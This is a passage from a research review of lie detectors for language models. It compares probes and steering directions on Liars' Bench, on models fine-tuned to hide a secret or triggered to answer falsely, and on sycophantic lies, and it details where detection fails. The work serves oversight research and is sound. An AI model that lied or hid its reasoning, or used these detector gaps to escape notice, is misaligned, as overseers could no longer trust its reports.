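| Did-You-Lie | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in chat format | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus forced wrong answers | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

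All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4 on the obedience test, meaning they mostly gave disobedient truths higher deception scores than obedient falsehoods. The remaining probe scored 0.000 on the belief test.

Von Klinski and colleagues developed the probe in the bottom row. Its training data include prompts such as "always answer with No", followed by a question whose right answer is "Yes", so the obedient answer is always false. They acknowledge that a probe trained this way should be expected to pass tests designed around the same problem. Its AUROC of 0.976 when true and false answers both appear under a persona prompt is better evidence. The Did-You-Lie probe scored below chance on that test.

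A probe can pass all three tests and still fail to detect lying. On Gemma 4 31B, the Did-You-Lie probe passed them almost perfectly, yet its AUROC was 0.171 when both kinds of answer appeared under the persona prompt. The cause was something the tests did not cover, and von Klinski and colleagues have not identified it.

### When a denial gives the lie away

The false denials of knowledge in Liars' Bench show how well a detector can do by recognising a phrase. Al Zami and colleagues counted 139 lies and 2,000 honest answers in the Llama data. Of the lies, 125 deny knowing the answer, but only 135 of the honest answers do. Consider a rule that flags every denial and never looks at the activations:

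recall = 125/139 = 0.90

false positive rate = 135/2,000 = 0.07

AUROC = (recall + 1 − false positive rate) / 2 = 0.916

(The last formula holds for any score with only two values, because half of each tied pair counts.)

The direction built from characters who deny knowledge had an AUROC of 0.919 on these data, barely better than the rule. At the benchmark's threshold, it flagged 88% of the lies, 95% of the honest denials and none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge. This amounts to about 122 lies caught and 128 false alarms, but the false alarms have little effect on balanced accuracy because honest denials are rare in this dataset.

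To remove the effect of wording, Al Zami and colleagues kept only the 190 replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." These are the AUROCs before and after:

| Direction | All answers | Identical replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original role-play | 0.593 | 0.715 |
| Characters who deny knowledge | 0.919 | 0.712 |
| Widened role-play | 0.912 | 0.721 |
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.936 | 0.779 |
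| Known versus unknowable questions | 0.865 | 0.793 |
| Upper end of the range for random directions | 0.926 | 0.733 |

If a detector's AUROC falls sharply once the wording is the same, much of its earlier success came from wording. Here the AUROC fell by about 0.2 for the two directions that include characters who deny knowledge. The bottom row suggests that an AUROC of 0.72 is not even a modest success.

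### How well a random direction does

Al Zami and colleagues calculated the random range as follows:

1. Draw a number from a bell curve for each of the 8,192 entries of the residual stream, and scale the resulting vector to length 1.
2. Score the test answers with it and calculate the AUROC.
3. Repeat this for 1,000 random directions and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

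On the identical replies, the range extends up to 0.733, so all three role-play directions fall inside it. That counts against them but doesn't prove that they ignore lying, since a weak lie detector could also fall inside the range. Redrawing the random directions moves the upper end by up to about 0.01, so a result within that distance of it is borderline.

Many of Yen's random directions also scored far from 0.5. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) gives a rough explanation. Let δ be the difference between the mean activations of the lies and the honest answers in the test, let Σ be the within-class covariance, and let D be the number of dimensions. Along a random direction, the squared gap between the class means averages |δ|²/D. The variance within a class averages tr(Σ)/D, where tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances of all the entries. D cancels, so

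typical gap in standard deviations ≈ √(|δ|² / tr(Σ))

and the AUROC is Φ(gap/√2), as before. About half of all random directions will point the wrong way and score below 0.5.

Suppose every entry has variance 1 and the class means are 2 standard deviations apart. The best direction then has an AUROC of 0.92, but the typical gap along a random direction is √(4/8,192), or 0.02 standard deviations, and 95% of random directions score between 0.49 and 0.51. Real activations can be very different from this example. If |δ|² is a fifth of tr(Σ), 95% of random directions score between 0.27 and 0.73, which is close to the measured range. The formula is only approximate. It predicted an average AUROC of 0.570, while the measured average was 0.599, and it did not correctly predict which models would score higher.

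Sampling error explains only part of the range. With 78 lies and 112 honest answers, useless directions would fall between about 0.42 and 0.58 from sampling error alone. The rest of the range must come from real differences between the two groups of answers, which may have nothing to do with lying.

A wide range of AUROCs from random directions therefore suggests a problem with the test set. On the full set of false denials, the top of the range is 0.926, because most lies deny knowledge and most honest answers don't, and a difference that large shows up along many directions. An AUROC of 0.9 on that set is almost no evidence that a direction detects lies. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared MASK scenarios with ordinary user conversations and found that random directions stayed near 0.5 at every layer of six models. It used only ten draws, which is too few to locate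 the ends of a 95% range but enough to show the contrast. The tester has to measure the range on each test set, at the layer the detector reads.

### Stricter random comparisons

Beating random directions is a fairly weak test, because most of them have nothing in common with a direction computed from real prompts. *SteerCheck* (2026) therefore adds two comparisons. The first draws random directions from the space spanned by the eight axes along which activations vary most. The second keeps the original contrast pairs but randomly chooses which member of each pair to subtract from the other, then averages the differences. The resulting directions come from the same prompts and method but have no consistent link to the honest and deceptive labels.

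The coin-flip comparison can be too strict. If every pair differs in nearly the same way, the average still points along the original direction or against it, however the coins land. Once scaled to length 1, that vector detects lies about as well as the original, or equally well in reverse. If the original direction did worse than this vector, we would therefore learn little about what the original measures.

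Al Zami and colleagues instead used random characters, drawing 35 roles from a public collection of 274. They ran these roles through the same questions, prompt variants and judging as their own characters. Then they divided the roles at random into groups and took the difference between a group of 12 and a group of 13, the same sizes as in the widened direction. This gave them a role-play direction with no intended connection to honesty. They compared their own direction with the directions from 99 such divisions, and chose the tests before scoring anything.

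Contrasts between random roles separated lies from honest answers surprisingly well. On a separate collection of 1,730 lies and 498 honest answers from Llama, their median AUROC was 0.804, and 97.5% of them scored below 0.955. The widened direction passed this test with 0.977. It failed on the false denials, where it scored 0.912 and the upper limit for random roles was 0.938.

The comparison also weakens the case for the ten characters that Al Zami and colleagues added. Adding them raised the average AUROC over five kinds of lie by 0.101, but about one in six random additions to random contrasts raised it as much. The widened direction still scored higher than the random contrasts on that average. All the random groups come from a single draw of 35 roles, so another draw might give somewhat different limits.

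### A direction for knowing the answer

A reply that denies knowing the answer is a lie only if the model knows it, so Al Zami and colleagues built a direction for knowledge. They had Claude Opus write 60 questions with well-known answers and 60 with answers nobody can know, such as unrecorded details of real places. They put each question into the benchmark's template and wrote a denial into the model's reply, using the same two wordings for every question. They then subtracted the average activations for the unknowable questions from the average for the known ones to get the knowledge direction. Both groups contain the same replies, so the subtraction cancels the effect of their wording.

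On the identical replies, this direction had an AUROC of 0.793, and it was above the random range at 15 of the 16 layers tested. This evidence is tentative, because the 95% interval (0.728 to 0.852) extends just below the random limit of 0.733. On a wider set that includes differently worded denials, the direction scored 0.728, just above the random limit of 0.726. The probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions did about as well on the identical replies, at 0.779, although it wasn't designed to measure knowledge.

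To check whether the result depended on particular questions, they built 1,000 more directions, each by dividing the same questions into two groups with equal shares of known and unknowable questions. None of these did as well as the original direction on the same replies. They chose this check only after the random division they had planned proved uninformative.

If a model knows the answer, it is lying only when it denies knowing it. Across the full dataset, the knowledge direction scored 0.865, but the score dropped to 0.349 when Al Zami and colleagues removed the part of the direction that responds to the wording of a denial. The drop makes sense because most honest answers in the dataset truthfully claim knowledge, so the model presumably knows the answer in those cases too. Someone using this direction as a lie detector would have to identify the denials first and score only those.

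### What the text alone gives away

A text-only classifier is a useful baseline for any detector that reads activations. The tester trains it on the text of the examples used to find the direction, then compares it with the detector on the same test answers. If the classifier does about as well, the test gives no evidence that the activations reveal anything the text doesn't, though the detector may still be using some other signal.

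*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared an activation probe with a text classifier for detecting sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The classifier used only word frequencies, giving more weight to rarer words. For Gemma-3-12B, it reached an AUROC of 0.97 on factual questions and 0.91 on opinions, within 0.03 of the probe. For Llama-3.1-8B, it reached 0.88 and 0.84, and the probe was ahead by 0.03 to 0.08. Only the Llama result gives much reason to think that the activations added information beyond word frequencies.

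The baseline should have everything the subject model had as input, including the system prompt and the question. On the identical replies, a classifier given only the reply would score every answer the same, so its AUROC would be exactly 0.5. That would wrongly suggest that the text contains no clues to lying, even though the questions still differ.

The same check is worth running on the fitting data. A text classifier could tell the known questions from the unknowable ones 95% of the time, so the knowledge direction may partly reflect the type of question. Al Zami and colleagues then fitted a new direction on more closely matched pairs, but the classifier could still tell these apart 86% of the time. The new direction scored 0.796 on the identical replies. This adds little independent support, because the new direction was almost parallel to the first and they tested it on the same answers.

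Another language model that reads the transcript is a stronger baseline than word frequencies. On Liars' Bench, such a judge was the best detector overall but could not detect the false denials, so they are still a useful test if the tester controls for wording.

Testers can also collect honest text that looks deceptive and check whether the probe flags it. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) applied Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes to sarcasm, games in which the user asks for only wrong answers, and requests to recite or translate someone else's deceptive line. The probes often had high false positive rates. Some of these false positives may not be mistakes for a lie detector, since a wrong answer in a game might still be a lie under Cooney and colleagues' definition. But flagging a translation of someone else's lie is clearly a false alarm, because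 the model isn't asserting what it translates.

Another simple check is to compare how well the detector identifies deception with and without an explicit instruction to deceive. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00 with the instruction and 0.53 to 0.72 without it. In one uninstructed case, the response labelled deceptive disclosed a security breach in nearly the same words as the truthful response, and the detector's scores for the two differed by less than 0.01. The large gap in AUROC suggests that the detector relies on the instruction or its effect on the wording, although uninstructed deception may also be harder to detect for other reasons.

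### Reading a trained liar's transcript with the original model

For a model organism fine-tuned to lie about a secret, a further control is to run the original model, which lacks the secret, on the same transcripts. If the original model's activations also separate the lies from the honest answers, the difference is visible in the text, and the organism is a poor test of whether the detector picks up hidden knowledge.

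Al Zami and colleagues ran this check on a fine-tuned Llama model that knows the user's gender and denies it. The knowledge direction had an AUROC of 0.861 on the fine-tuned model's activations and 0.629 on the original model's activations for the same transcripts. They had built the direction separately in each model, but refitting doesn't explain the gap, because the original model's direction had an AUROC of 0.865 on the fine-tuned model's activations.

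However, the random range for the fine-tuned model reached 0.824, so the direction scored less than 0.04 above it. When Al Zami and colleagues rebuilt the direction without the benchmark's template, it scored 0.747, below the top of that range.

Two other Llama organisms answer falsely when a trigger appears. On one, the knowledge direction scored 0.943 with the fine-tuned model's activations and 0.937 in the control, which used the original model's activations. On the other, it scored 0.940 and 0.937. The trigger is visible in the text and the control scores are nearly as high, so the high scores are not evidence that the direction detects anything about the fine-tuned model's internal state.

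Something other than lying could cause even a large score gap between the two models. Fine-tuning a model to deny knowing the user's gender may change how it processes any question about gender, whether or not it knows the answer. The lies and honest answers in this test also differ in topic, so that change could be enough to give them different scores. To check this, one could train another model to give the same denials without ever teaching it the user's gender. If its denials scored just as highly, the score would reflect the topic or the training rather than hidden knowledge.

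### Results on other models

Al Zami and colleagues repeated the identical-wording test on three other models. For Qwen, they reconstructed the set of identical replies from the raw data, and for Gemma, they could match only the opening sentence.

| | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lies / honest denials | 78 / 112 | 494 / 729 | 435 / 128 | 34 / 85 |
| Original role-play | 0.715 | 0.784 | 0.504 | 0.484 |
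| Characters who deny knowledge | 0.712 | 0.647 | 0.550 | 0.530 |
| Widened role-play | 0.721 | 0.760 | 0.518 | 0.624 |
| Knowledge direction | 0.793 | 0.840 | 0.602 | 0.585 |
| Upper end of the random range | 0.733 | 0.755 | 0.584 | 0.622 |

The Mistral results are the strongest support for the knowledge direction, with a much larger sample and a clear margin. The original role-play direction also scored above the range for random directions on Mistral, which contradicts the idea that role-play directions respond only to wording. The direction built from characters who deny knowledge did no better on Mistral than on Llama, and it flagged 99.8% of Mistral's honest denials.

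On Qwen, the knowledge direction's AUROC of 0.602 is only 0.018 above the range, and a score that low would be of little use anyway. Gemma's 34 lies are too few to settle much, because sampling error alone could give a useless direction an AUROC of about 0.61. But on a slightly wider set of Gemma's denials, the knowledge direction scored 0.378, which means it tended to rank honest denials above lies.

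The fine-tuning result didn't carry over either. On the Mistral version of the model that hides the user's gender, the knowledge direction scored 0.440, below the random limit of 0.765.

### Topic, difficulty and familiarity

Even when the replies are matched, the questions differ, because the model lies about questions it can answer and gives honest denials to questions it can't. Suppose the model knows the answers to 70 of 100 biology questions and 30 of 100 computing questions, and denies knowing any of them. It then gives 70 lies and 30 honest denials about biology, and 30 lies and 70 honest denials about computing. A direction that detected only whether a question was about biology would have a recall of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 0.3, so its AUROC would be 0.70.

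A tester can check for this by comparing lies only with honest answers on the same topic:

within-topic AUROC = (same-topic pairs in which the lie scores higher + half of the tied pairs) / (all same-topic pairs)

The biology direction would score 0.5 on this measure. If a detector's AUROC falls towards 0.5 within topics, topic explains most of its apparent success.

Difficulty is harder to control. Questions that a model can answer probably tend to use more familiar names and terms, so a direction that measured familiarity could separate lies from honest denials even within a topic. The knowledge direction has a related weakness, because nobody could answer its unknowable questions, whereas the benchmark's honest denials concern questions that have answers the model doesn't know. Al Zami and colleagues conclude that their results are consistent with the direction measuring what the model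 knows but don't establish that it does. They also designed the direction after seeing other detectors fail on the same data, so the false denials were not a blind test.

A stronger experiment would hold the question fixed as well as the reply. A researcher could teach half of a set of obscure facts to one copy of a model and the other half to a second copy, then have both copies deny knowing any of them. Each question would then produce a lie from one copy and an honest denial from the other, in the same words. A direction that responded only to topic, difficulty or wording should not consistently score the lies higher.

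## How detectors do on kinds of lie they were not built from

A detector that passes every control on one collection of lies may still miss lies told for other reasons. Testers who have only substitute lies can make them less and less like the prompts used to fit the detector and measure how quickly detection gets worse. Detectors mostly keep working when only the questions and wording change. They do noticeably worse when the reason for lying changes, and many perform close to chance when the lying comes from training instead of the prompt.

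### New questions and new prompts

Cooney and colleagues ran the mildest version of this test on 31 open-weight models, from 2 billion to about a trillion parameters. The lies were trivia answers from Varied Deception. They refitted every detector for each model and set its threshold to flag 1% of Alpaca answers. The Apollo probe, which is trained on unfinished statements of fact under honest and deceptive system prompts, had a median balanced accuracy of 0.84, and the Cooney team's own Did-You-Lie probe had a median of 0.82.

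The Did-You-Lie probe reads the activations behind the model's reply to a question about its own answer. The researchers build it in five steps:

1. They give the model a system prompt telling it to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then double down.
2. They ask which country a famous city is in, and keep only the questions that the model gets right when asked neutrally.
3. They ask whether it lied in its last message and have it reply yes or no.
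4. They discard the cases in which an honest model falsely confesses.
5. They train a classifier on the residual stream at the yes-or-no token, at a single layer.

Some of the liars deny having lied, so "no" can follow a lie as well as an honest answer, and the classifier has to use something other than that word. Asking whether the answer was honest or truthful, instead of whether it was a lie, lowered the median slightly, to 0.79.

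If the detector also flags 1% of the honest trivia answers, a balanced accuracy of 0.84 means a recall of 0.69. That is a good result for a probe trained on unfinished facts, but the test wasn't quite blind, because Cooney and colleagues chose each detector's layer and type of classifier on a validation set of the same kind of lie. The validation set did use separate questions and prompts.

Balanced accuracy was generally higher in more capable models. Its rank correlation with a published capability index was between 0.41 and 0.71 for the four detectors. There were large exceptions, such as Gemma 4 31B, where the Apollo probe reached 0.95 and the Did-You-Lie probe only 0.68. Cooney and colleagues take the trend as some evidence that more capable models represent their own honesty in a more accessible way. The trend could also arise because more capable models are better at lying when told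 to, which would leave fewer truthful answers labelled as lies.

### Other reasons for lying

Detectors also do worse when the motive or setting of the lie changes. Al Zami and colleagues trained six logistic-regression probes at layer 40 of Llama 3.3 70B. Five were each trained on the model's answers from a different Liars' Bench dataset, and the sixth on a set of honest and deceptive instruction pairs. When every probe was tested on all six datasets, the average AUROC was 0.983 on the probe's own dataset and 0.732 on the others. In 6 of the 30 cross-dataset tests, the AUROC was below 0.5, which means the probe usually ranked honest answers above lies.

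Some kinds of lie were much harder to reach from outside than others. The next table compares these probes with the widened role-play direction, which uses no labelled lies:

| Test set | Average AUROC of probes trained on one other set | AUROC of the widened role-play direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lies on instruction | 0.827 | 0.978 |
| Instruction pairs | 0.824 | 1.000 |
| Insider trading | 0.800 | 0.980 |
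| A "convincing game" | 0.787 | 0.912 |
| False denials of knowledge | 0.584 | 0.912 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.571 | 0.712 |
| Average | 0.732 | 0.916 |

The role-play direction's score on false denials owes a lot to their wording, but its lead survives without them (0.917 against 0.758).

A probe trained on five of the datasets and tested on the sixth averaged 0.850. With the false denials left out, it reached 0.915, matching the role-play direction. Training on several kinds of lie therefore helped a lot on this benchmark, about as much as replacing labelled lies with role-play.

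It is less clear what these detectors have in common. Al Zami and colleagues also built a direction by contrasting flatterers and yes-men with blunt critics, none of whom had a deceptive role. In the comparison without false denials, it scored 0.936, higher than all the deception directions, but it scored 0.167 on the false denials. Flattery and lying may share a signal in Llama, or all these directions may respond partly to something broader, such as a model giving the reply the situation seems to call for.

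The role-play direction's advantage carried over to two of the three other models. These are results at each model's middle layer, which the researchers had fixed in advance:

| | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC, probes trained on one other set | 0.732 | 0.716 | 0.746 | 0.559 |
| AUROC, widened role-play | 0.916 | 0.810 | 0.921 | 0.453 |
| Share of lies caught by widened role-play, 1% of honest answers flagged | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
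| The same, 10% of honest answers flagged | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Share caught by the best of six detectors, 1% flagged | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.03 |

The thresholds here come from each dataset's own honest answers, so the low recall isn't caused by a threshold carried over from Alpaca. With thresholds that flagged 1% of honest answers, none of the six detectors caught half of the lies on any model. On Qwen, a threshold that flagged 10% of honest answers caught only 14% of the lies, barely more than the 10% expected from flagging answers at random.

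Poor role-play doesn't seem to explain the direction's failure on Qwen. A judge had rated only 28% of Qwen's role-play fully in character, so Al Zami and colleagues moved the role descriptions into the user's message and told Qwen to stay in character. That raised the share to 69%, but the direction's average AUROC rose only from 0.453 to 0.469. Nobody has yet explained the failure.

Gemma's good result also depends on the layer. The role-play direction averaged 0.921 at layer 31 of 62 but 0.425 at layer 28. It beat the probes trained on one dataset at all 16 depths tested in Llama, but at only nine of the 16 in Mistral and seven in Gemma. Fixing the middle layer in advance was fair, but someone who had fixed a slightly earlier layer would have reported that role-play directions fail on Gemma.

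### An outside competition

Aletheia's Quest, the lie-detection competition mentioned earlier, gave a more independent test. Its lies come from fine-tuned models and models prompted to lie, and entries compete on mean AUROC. Al Zami and colleagues wrote down and froze their procedure before looking at any test data, then scored the eight of the ten datasets that they could read. They compared the results with the 30 published entries, recalculated over the same eight:

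| Detector | Mean AUROC | Rank it would have had |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best entry | 0.868 | 1 |
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.784 | 5 |
| Widened role-play | 0.705 | 11 |
| Widened role-play plus the knowledge direction | 0.657 | 16 |

The combined detector was the one they had chosen in advance as their main entry. On one fine-tuned model its AUROC was only 0.189.

On Llama's five Liars' Bench datasets, the order was reversed. The combined detector scored 0.906, widened role-play 0.899 and the instruction probe 0.778. So a detector's lead on one benchmark, even one averaged over five kinds of lie, is weak evidence that it will lead on another. The researchers developed their directions after seeing results on part of Liars' Bench, which may have helped those directions score higher there.

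The winning method in the track that allowed access to activations used the suspect model's judgement of its own transcript. Asking a model whether it lied can work well if the model is capable enough. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), the largest model, Qwen3-235B, identified its own lies with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. Gemma 3 27B scored between 0.46 and 0.80, depending on the kind of lie and the way of asking.

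Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma to answer whether it had lied, training on half the kinds of lie they had collected and testing on the other half. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the trained kinds, but levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, hardly better than asking Gemma without fine-tuning it. Combining more datasets didn't help, and most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples.

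This experiment helps explain why steering directions fail, although it used fine-tuned models instead. A fine-tuned model can compute far more than one dot product, and these models had produced the lies themselves. If such a model also fails on new kinds of lie, then neither the simplicity of linear probes nor the use of lies written by someone else can be the whole problem. Training carried over between kinds of lie that were similar on the surface. Training on false claims of being unable to handle text drawings carried over to deliberately bad chess, since both involve feigned inability, but training on factual lies did not carry over to role-play.

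### Models trained to lie

The largest drop comes with models that lie because of fine-tuning. Cooney and colleagues tested their 13 model organisms on direct questions about their hidden behaviour, mixed with similar questions that the models should answer honestly. They again refitted each detector inside each model, using prompted lies, and calibrated it on Alpaca. These are the medians:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
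| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The detector in the bottom row uses the model's output probabilities instead of its activations. It asks the model 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to its answer, and classifies that answer by the relative probabilities of yes and no on each question.

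The Apollo and Did-You-Lie probes have the same AUROC on trained lies, but only one of them is close to chance at its threshold. Balanced accuracy is 0.5 plus half the difference between recall and the false positive rate, so a value of 0.52 means recall is 0.04 higher than the false positive rate. A probe could score 0.52 by catching 5% of the lies and flagging 1% of the honest answers, or by catching 60% of the lies and flagging 56% of the honest answers.

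With bell curves of equal spread, an AUROC of 0.75 corresponds to lies scoring 0.95 standard deviations above honest answers on average. A threshold that flags 1% of the honest answers then catches about 9% of the lies, for a balanced accuracy of 0.54. Halfway between the means, balanced accuracy would be 0.68. So most of the Apollo probe's remaining signal is lost at a threshold set on Alpaca. (This is only a rough guide, because the median AUROC and the median balanced accuracy may come from different models.)

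A better threshold would undo only part of the drop. By the same calculation, the best possible balanced accuracy is 0.83 at the earlier AUROC of 0.91, but 0.68 at an AUROC of 0.75. The remaining fall, from 0.68 to 0.52, is due to a poorly placed threshold.

The Did-You-Lie probe's 0.65 is close to the best possible for its AUROC, so its threshold seems to have transferred well, possibly because its calibration answers end with the same follow-up question as the test answers. Its score therefore comes from the same token in nearly the same local context each time. The Apollo probe averages over whole answers, which may be very different from those in Alpaca.

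These drops could come from the training or just from the unfamiliar type of lie. Cooney and colleagues also tested a Qwen model that they told to hide the user's gender without training it to, which helps separate the two. The Apollo probe was already at chance on that model, so it can fail on this kind of lie without any fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93, so its drop on the trained versions does seem to come from fine-tuning. This check covers only one base model and the two gender secrets out of the seven hidden behaviours.

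A language model that read the transcripts, including the written reasoning, did best on the trained liars, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. That comparison is unfair to the probes because Cooney and colleagues had filtered the training answers by their written reasoning, which taught these models to write down the evidence that the judge uses. On prompted lies, the same judge scored only 0.52 to 0.60 on Llama 3.3 70B and on Gemma 2 and 3 models, which don't write out reasoning before they answer. The judge would also lose its advantage on a model that hid its reasoning.

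It is unknown how far these results extend to lies that arise by accident in training. All 13 models came from two closely related base models, and they learned to lie by imitating answers given under a system prompt. They may therefore still resemble models prompted to lie. If so, lies with another origin could be harder to detect.

### Geometry that predicts transfer

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that when a direction fails on a new kind of lie, a direction that works for both the old and new kinds may still exist, but the fitting data may not have been enough to find it. So the failure alone doesn't establish that the model represents the new kind differently.

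Probes were fitted to Llama 3.3 70B at layer 33, using true and false statements of five types: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. They carried over well between these types and to most of the older deception tests they were tried on, but failed on sycophantic lies, where the AUROC was about 0.55.

To collect sycophantic lies, the researchers asked the model a science question and then asked again after a user had claimed expertise and named a preferred answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted that as a lie. For comparison, they used cases with the same user and question in which the model kept its original answer. (A model that defers to an expert may have changed its mind, so some of these labels are doubtful.)

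Chat training seems to widen the gap. Probes trained on four of the statement types had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of Llama 70B and 0.62 in the chat version. A detector developed on a base model may therefore lose accuracy on the chat version that people use.

Ying and colleagues could predict which probes would carry over by comparing directions with a weighted cosine. For directions a and b, and the covariance Σ of the test answers' activations,

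weighted cosine = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

The ordinary cosine leaves out Σ, so entries that hardly vary count as much as entries that vary a lot. For example, if two entries have variances of 100 and 1, the directions (1, 5) and (1, −5) look almost opposite by the ordinary cosine, which is −0.92, but their weighted cosine is (100 − 25)/(100 + 25) = 0.6. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary one.

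That fit is striking, but it is weaker evidence of predictive power than it appears. The weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two directions' scores on the test answers. One of those directions comes from a probe fitted to the kind of lie being tested. If that probe is nearly perfect, its scores closely follow the labels, so the correlation mostly measures how well the other direction's scores follow the labels. Al Zami and colleagues make a similar objection. On their data, the weighted cosine explained 82% of the variance in transfer, while the plain correlation between scores and labels explained 93%.

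The measure also needs labelled examples of the new kind of lie, so it can't predict whether a detector will work on lies nobody has collected examples of. Anyone who has the examples can calculate the AUROC directly. The measure is useful for understanding a failure afterwards, and it shows that two directions with a low ordinary cosine may still be measuring much the same thing.

### The case for one general direction

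Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all their datasets together, and it did about as well on each dataset as the best probe for that dataset alone. This is the best evidence for a general direction. In a related analysis, a single direction was 85% accurate on logical statements and 100% accurate on lies about insider trading. If one direction can do this, poor transfer between pairs of datasets doesn't prove that each kind of lie needs its own direction.

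However, a direction can work on every kind of lie in its training data even if those kinds share no signal. Suppose that four kinds of lie each raise a different, unrelated entry of the activation vector by 4 standard deviations. A probe for one kind has an AUROC of 0.998 on that kind and 0.5 on the others. Adding up the four entries gives a direction along which every kind is 4/√4 = 2 standard deviations above honest answers, for an AUROC of 0.92. On a fifth kind, which raises a fifth entry, the AUROC of this direction is 0.5. The sum looks general only because it was tested on the same kinds of lie it was built from.

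A fairer test leaves the whole kind of lie out of training. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe on five datasets and tested it on the one left out. Its average score of 0.850 is hard to explain without some shared signal. Hopkins and colleagues got 0.70 to 0.75 on kinds of lie left out of training, which is also above chance, although asking the model without any training scored nearly as high.

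Ying and colleagues also trained a combined probe on all their datasets. In one of these, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, and *true* statements count as lies because they go against what the user expects. Most lie-detection work wouldn't define them as lies, so an ordinary truth probe should fail on this set. But the combined probe does well on it, which means it gives true statements higher lie scores than false ones there and lower scores elsewhere. It couldn't do this just by recognising the prompt, since every statement in the set follows the same one. The combined direction must therefore use something besides truth, perhaps how well a statement fits what the prompt calls for.

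### The case for several narrower directions

Ying and colleagues also looked for directions that work on only one kind of truth or lie. They trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what was left, and repeated this several times. Then they did the same for directions shared by smaller groups of domains. They still found directions in the remaining activations that were highly accurate on one domain and near chance on the rest.

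In another experiment, they erased the information that predicts truth for one type of statement, then trained a new probe on each of the other types. Each probe was still perfect on its own type, but it failed completely on the erased type and carried over to only some of the remaining types. They conclude that directions of every degree of generality coexist.

Steering offers some evidence that narrow directions reflect more than incidental differences between the true and false examples of one dataset. Any such difference will produce a narrow direction, though it may have little to do with truth. In Llama 8B, most of the narrow directions made the model favour correct answers to factual questions more, while the general direction made it favour them less. The effects were small, and the narrow direction for sycophancy did more harm than the general one.

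Al Zami and colleagues took a probe trained on the false denials in Liars' Bench and added the score from their characters who deny knowledge. This raised AUROC from 0.949 to 0.978, so even this one kind of lie differs from honest answers along at least two directions.

The evidence seems to support a weak version of both cases. Lies in Llama appear to share enough signal for a probe to rank many new ones above honest answers. But much of what makes a probe nearly perfect on its own dataset is specific to that dataset, and training on only one kind of lie provides no way to separate the specific part from the shared part. There is less reason for optimism about models trained to lie, where even refitted probes lost most of their accuracy.

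Some lies may also leave nothing inside the model to detect. In one of Hopkins and colleagues' settings, earlier examples teach a model that the answer marked with a star is right. The model then picks a wrong starred answer and gives a reason that never mentions the star. The part of the model that writes the explanation may have no access to the fact that the star influenced the answer. If so, the explanation is false but sincere, and there is no contradictory belief for a direction to detect.

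### Matching the prompts to the lie

If several narrow directions exist, it makes sense to aim a detector at the lies one is worried about. Natarajan and colleagues did this by writing pairs of honest and deceptive system prompts for 16 types of deception, such as evasion, concealment and overt lies. They fitted a separate probe for each type on Gemma 2 9B and trained all the probes on the same unfinished statements of fact.

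The choice of system prompt accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC across 2,000 probes, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of facts. On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt accounted for 71.0%. The comparison included only three layers on Gemma, though, so it doesn't show that layers seldom matter.

On ten deception datasets, the probe built from the usual prompt pair had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The single best alternative, chosen on a small validation set, raised the mean by 0.032. Picking the best targeted probe separately for each dataset raised it by 0.108. The biggest gain was on MASK questions about known facts, where prompts about lying under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. Much of that gain came from correcting a reversed ranking, since reversing the original probe's scores would have given 0.626.

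The gain of 0.108 overstates what someone choosing a probe in advance should expect, because the researchers picked each winner on the same data they reported. When they picked the winner on one half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, against 6% by chance, so some of the matching is real. In a separate test on artificial examples of each type, the matching probe was among the top three for 8 of the 16 types, compared with about three types by chance. It beat the usual prompts for 12 of the 16.

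The 16 probes capture fewer than 16 separate signals. Six of them, including those for evasion, exaggeration and white lies, gave scores with an average correlation of 0.85. Only the counterfeiting probe formed a group of its own.

Running many targeted probes at once raises the overall false alarm rate. If 16 probes each flag 1% of honest answers and their false alarms are independent, together they flag about 15%. To keep the total at 1%, each probe could flag only about 0.06% of honest answers, which would lower recall. The combined rate is lower if the false alarms are correlated, but correlated probes also add less coverage. Targeted probes are most promising when someone is looking for a particular kind of lie.

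More varied fitting material isn't reliably better either. When Cooney and colleagues trained the Apollo probe on targeted pairs and tested it on Varied Deception, its median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen 3.6 27B but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on Qwen 3.5 27B. Al Zami and colleagues expanded their role-play from 30 questions to 150, covering many more forms of deception, and the average AUROC over five kinds of lie fell from 0.899 to 0.881. Most of the drop was on false denials, and it came largely from questions that honest characters answered by saying they didn't know.

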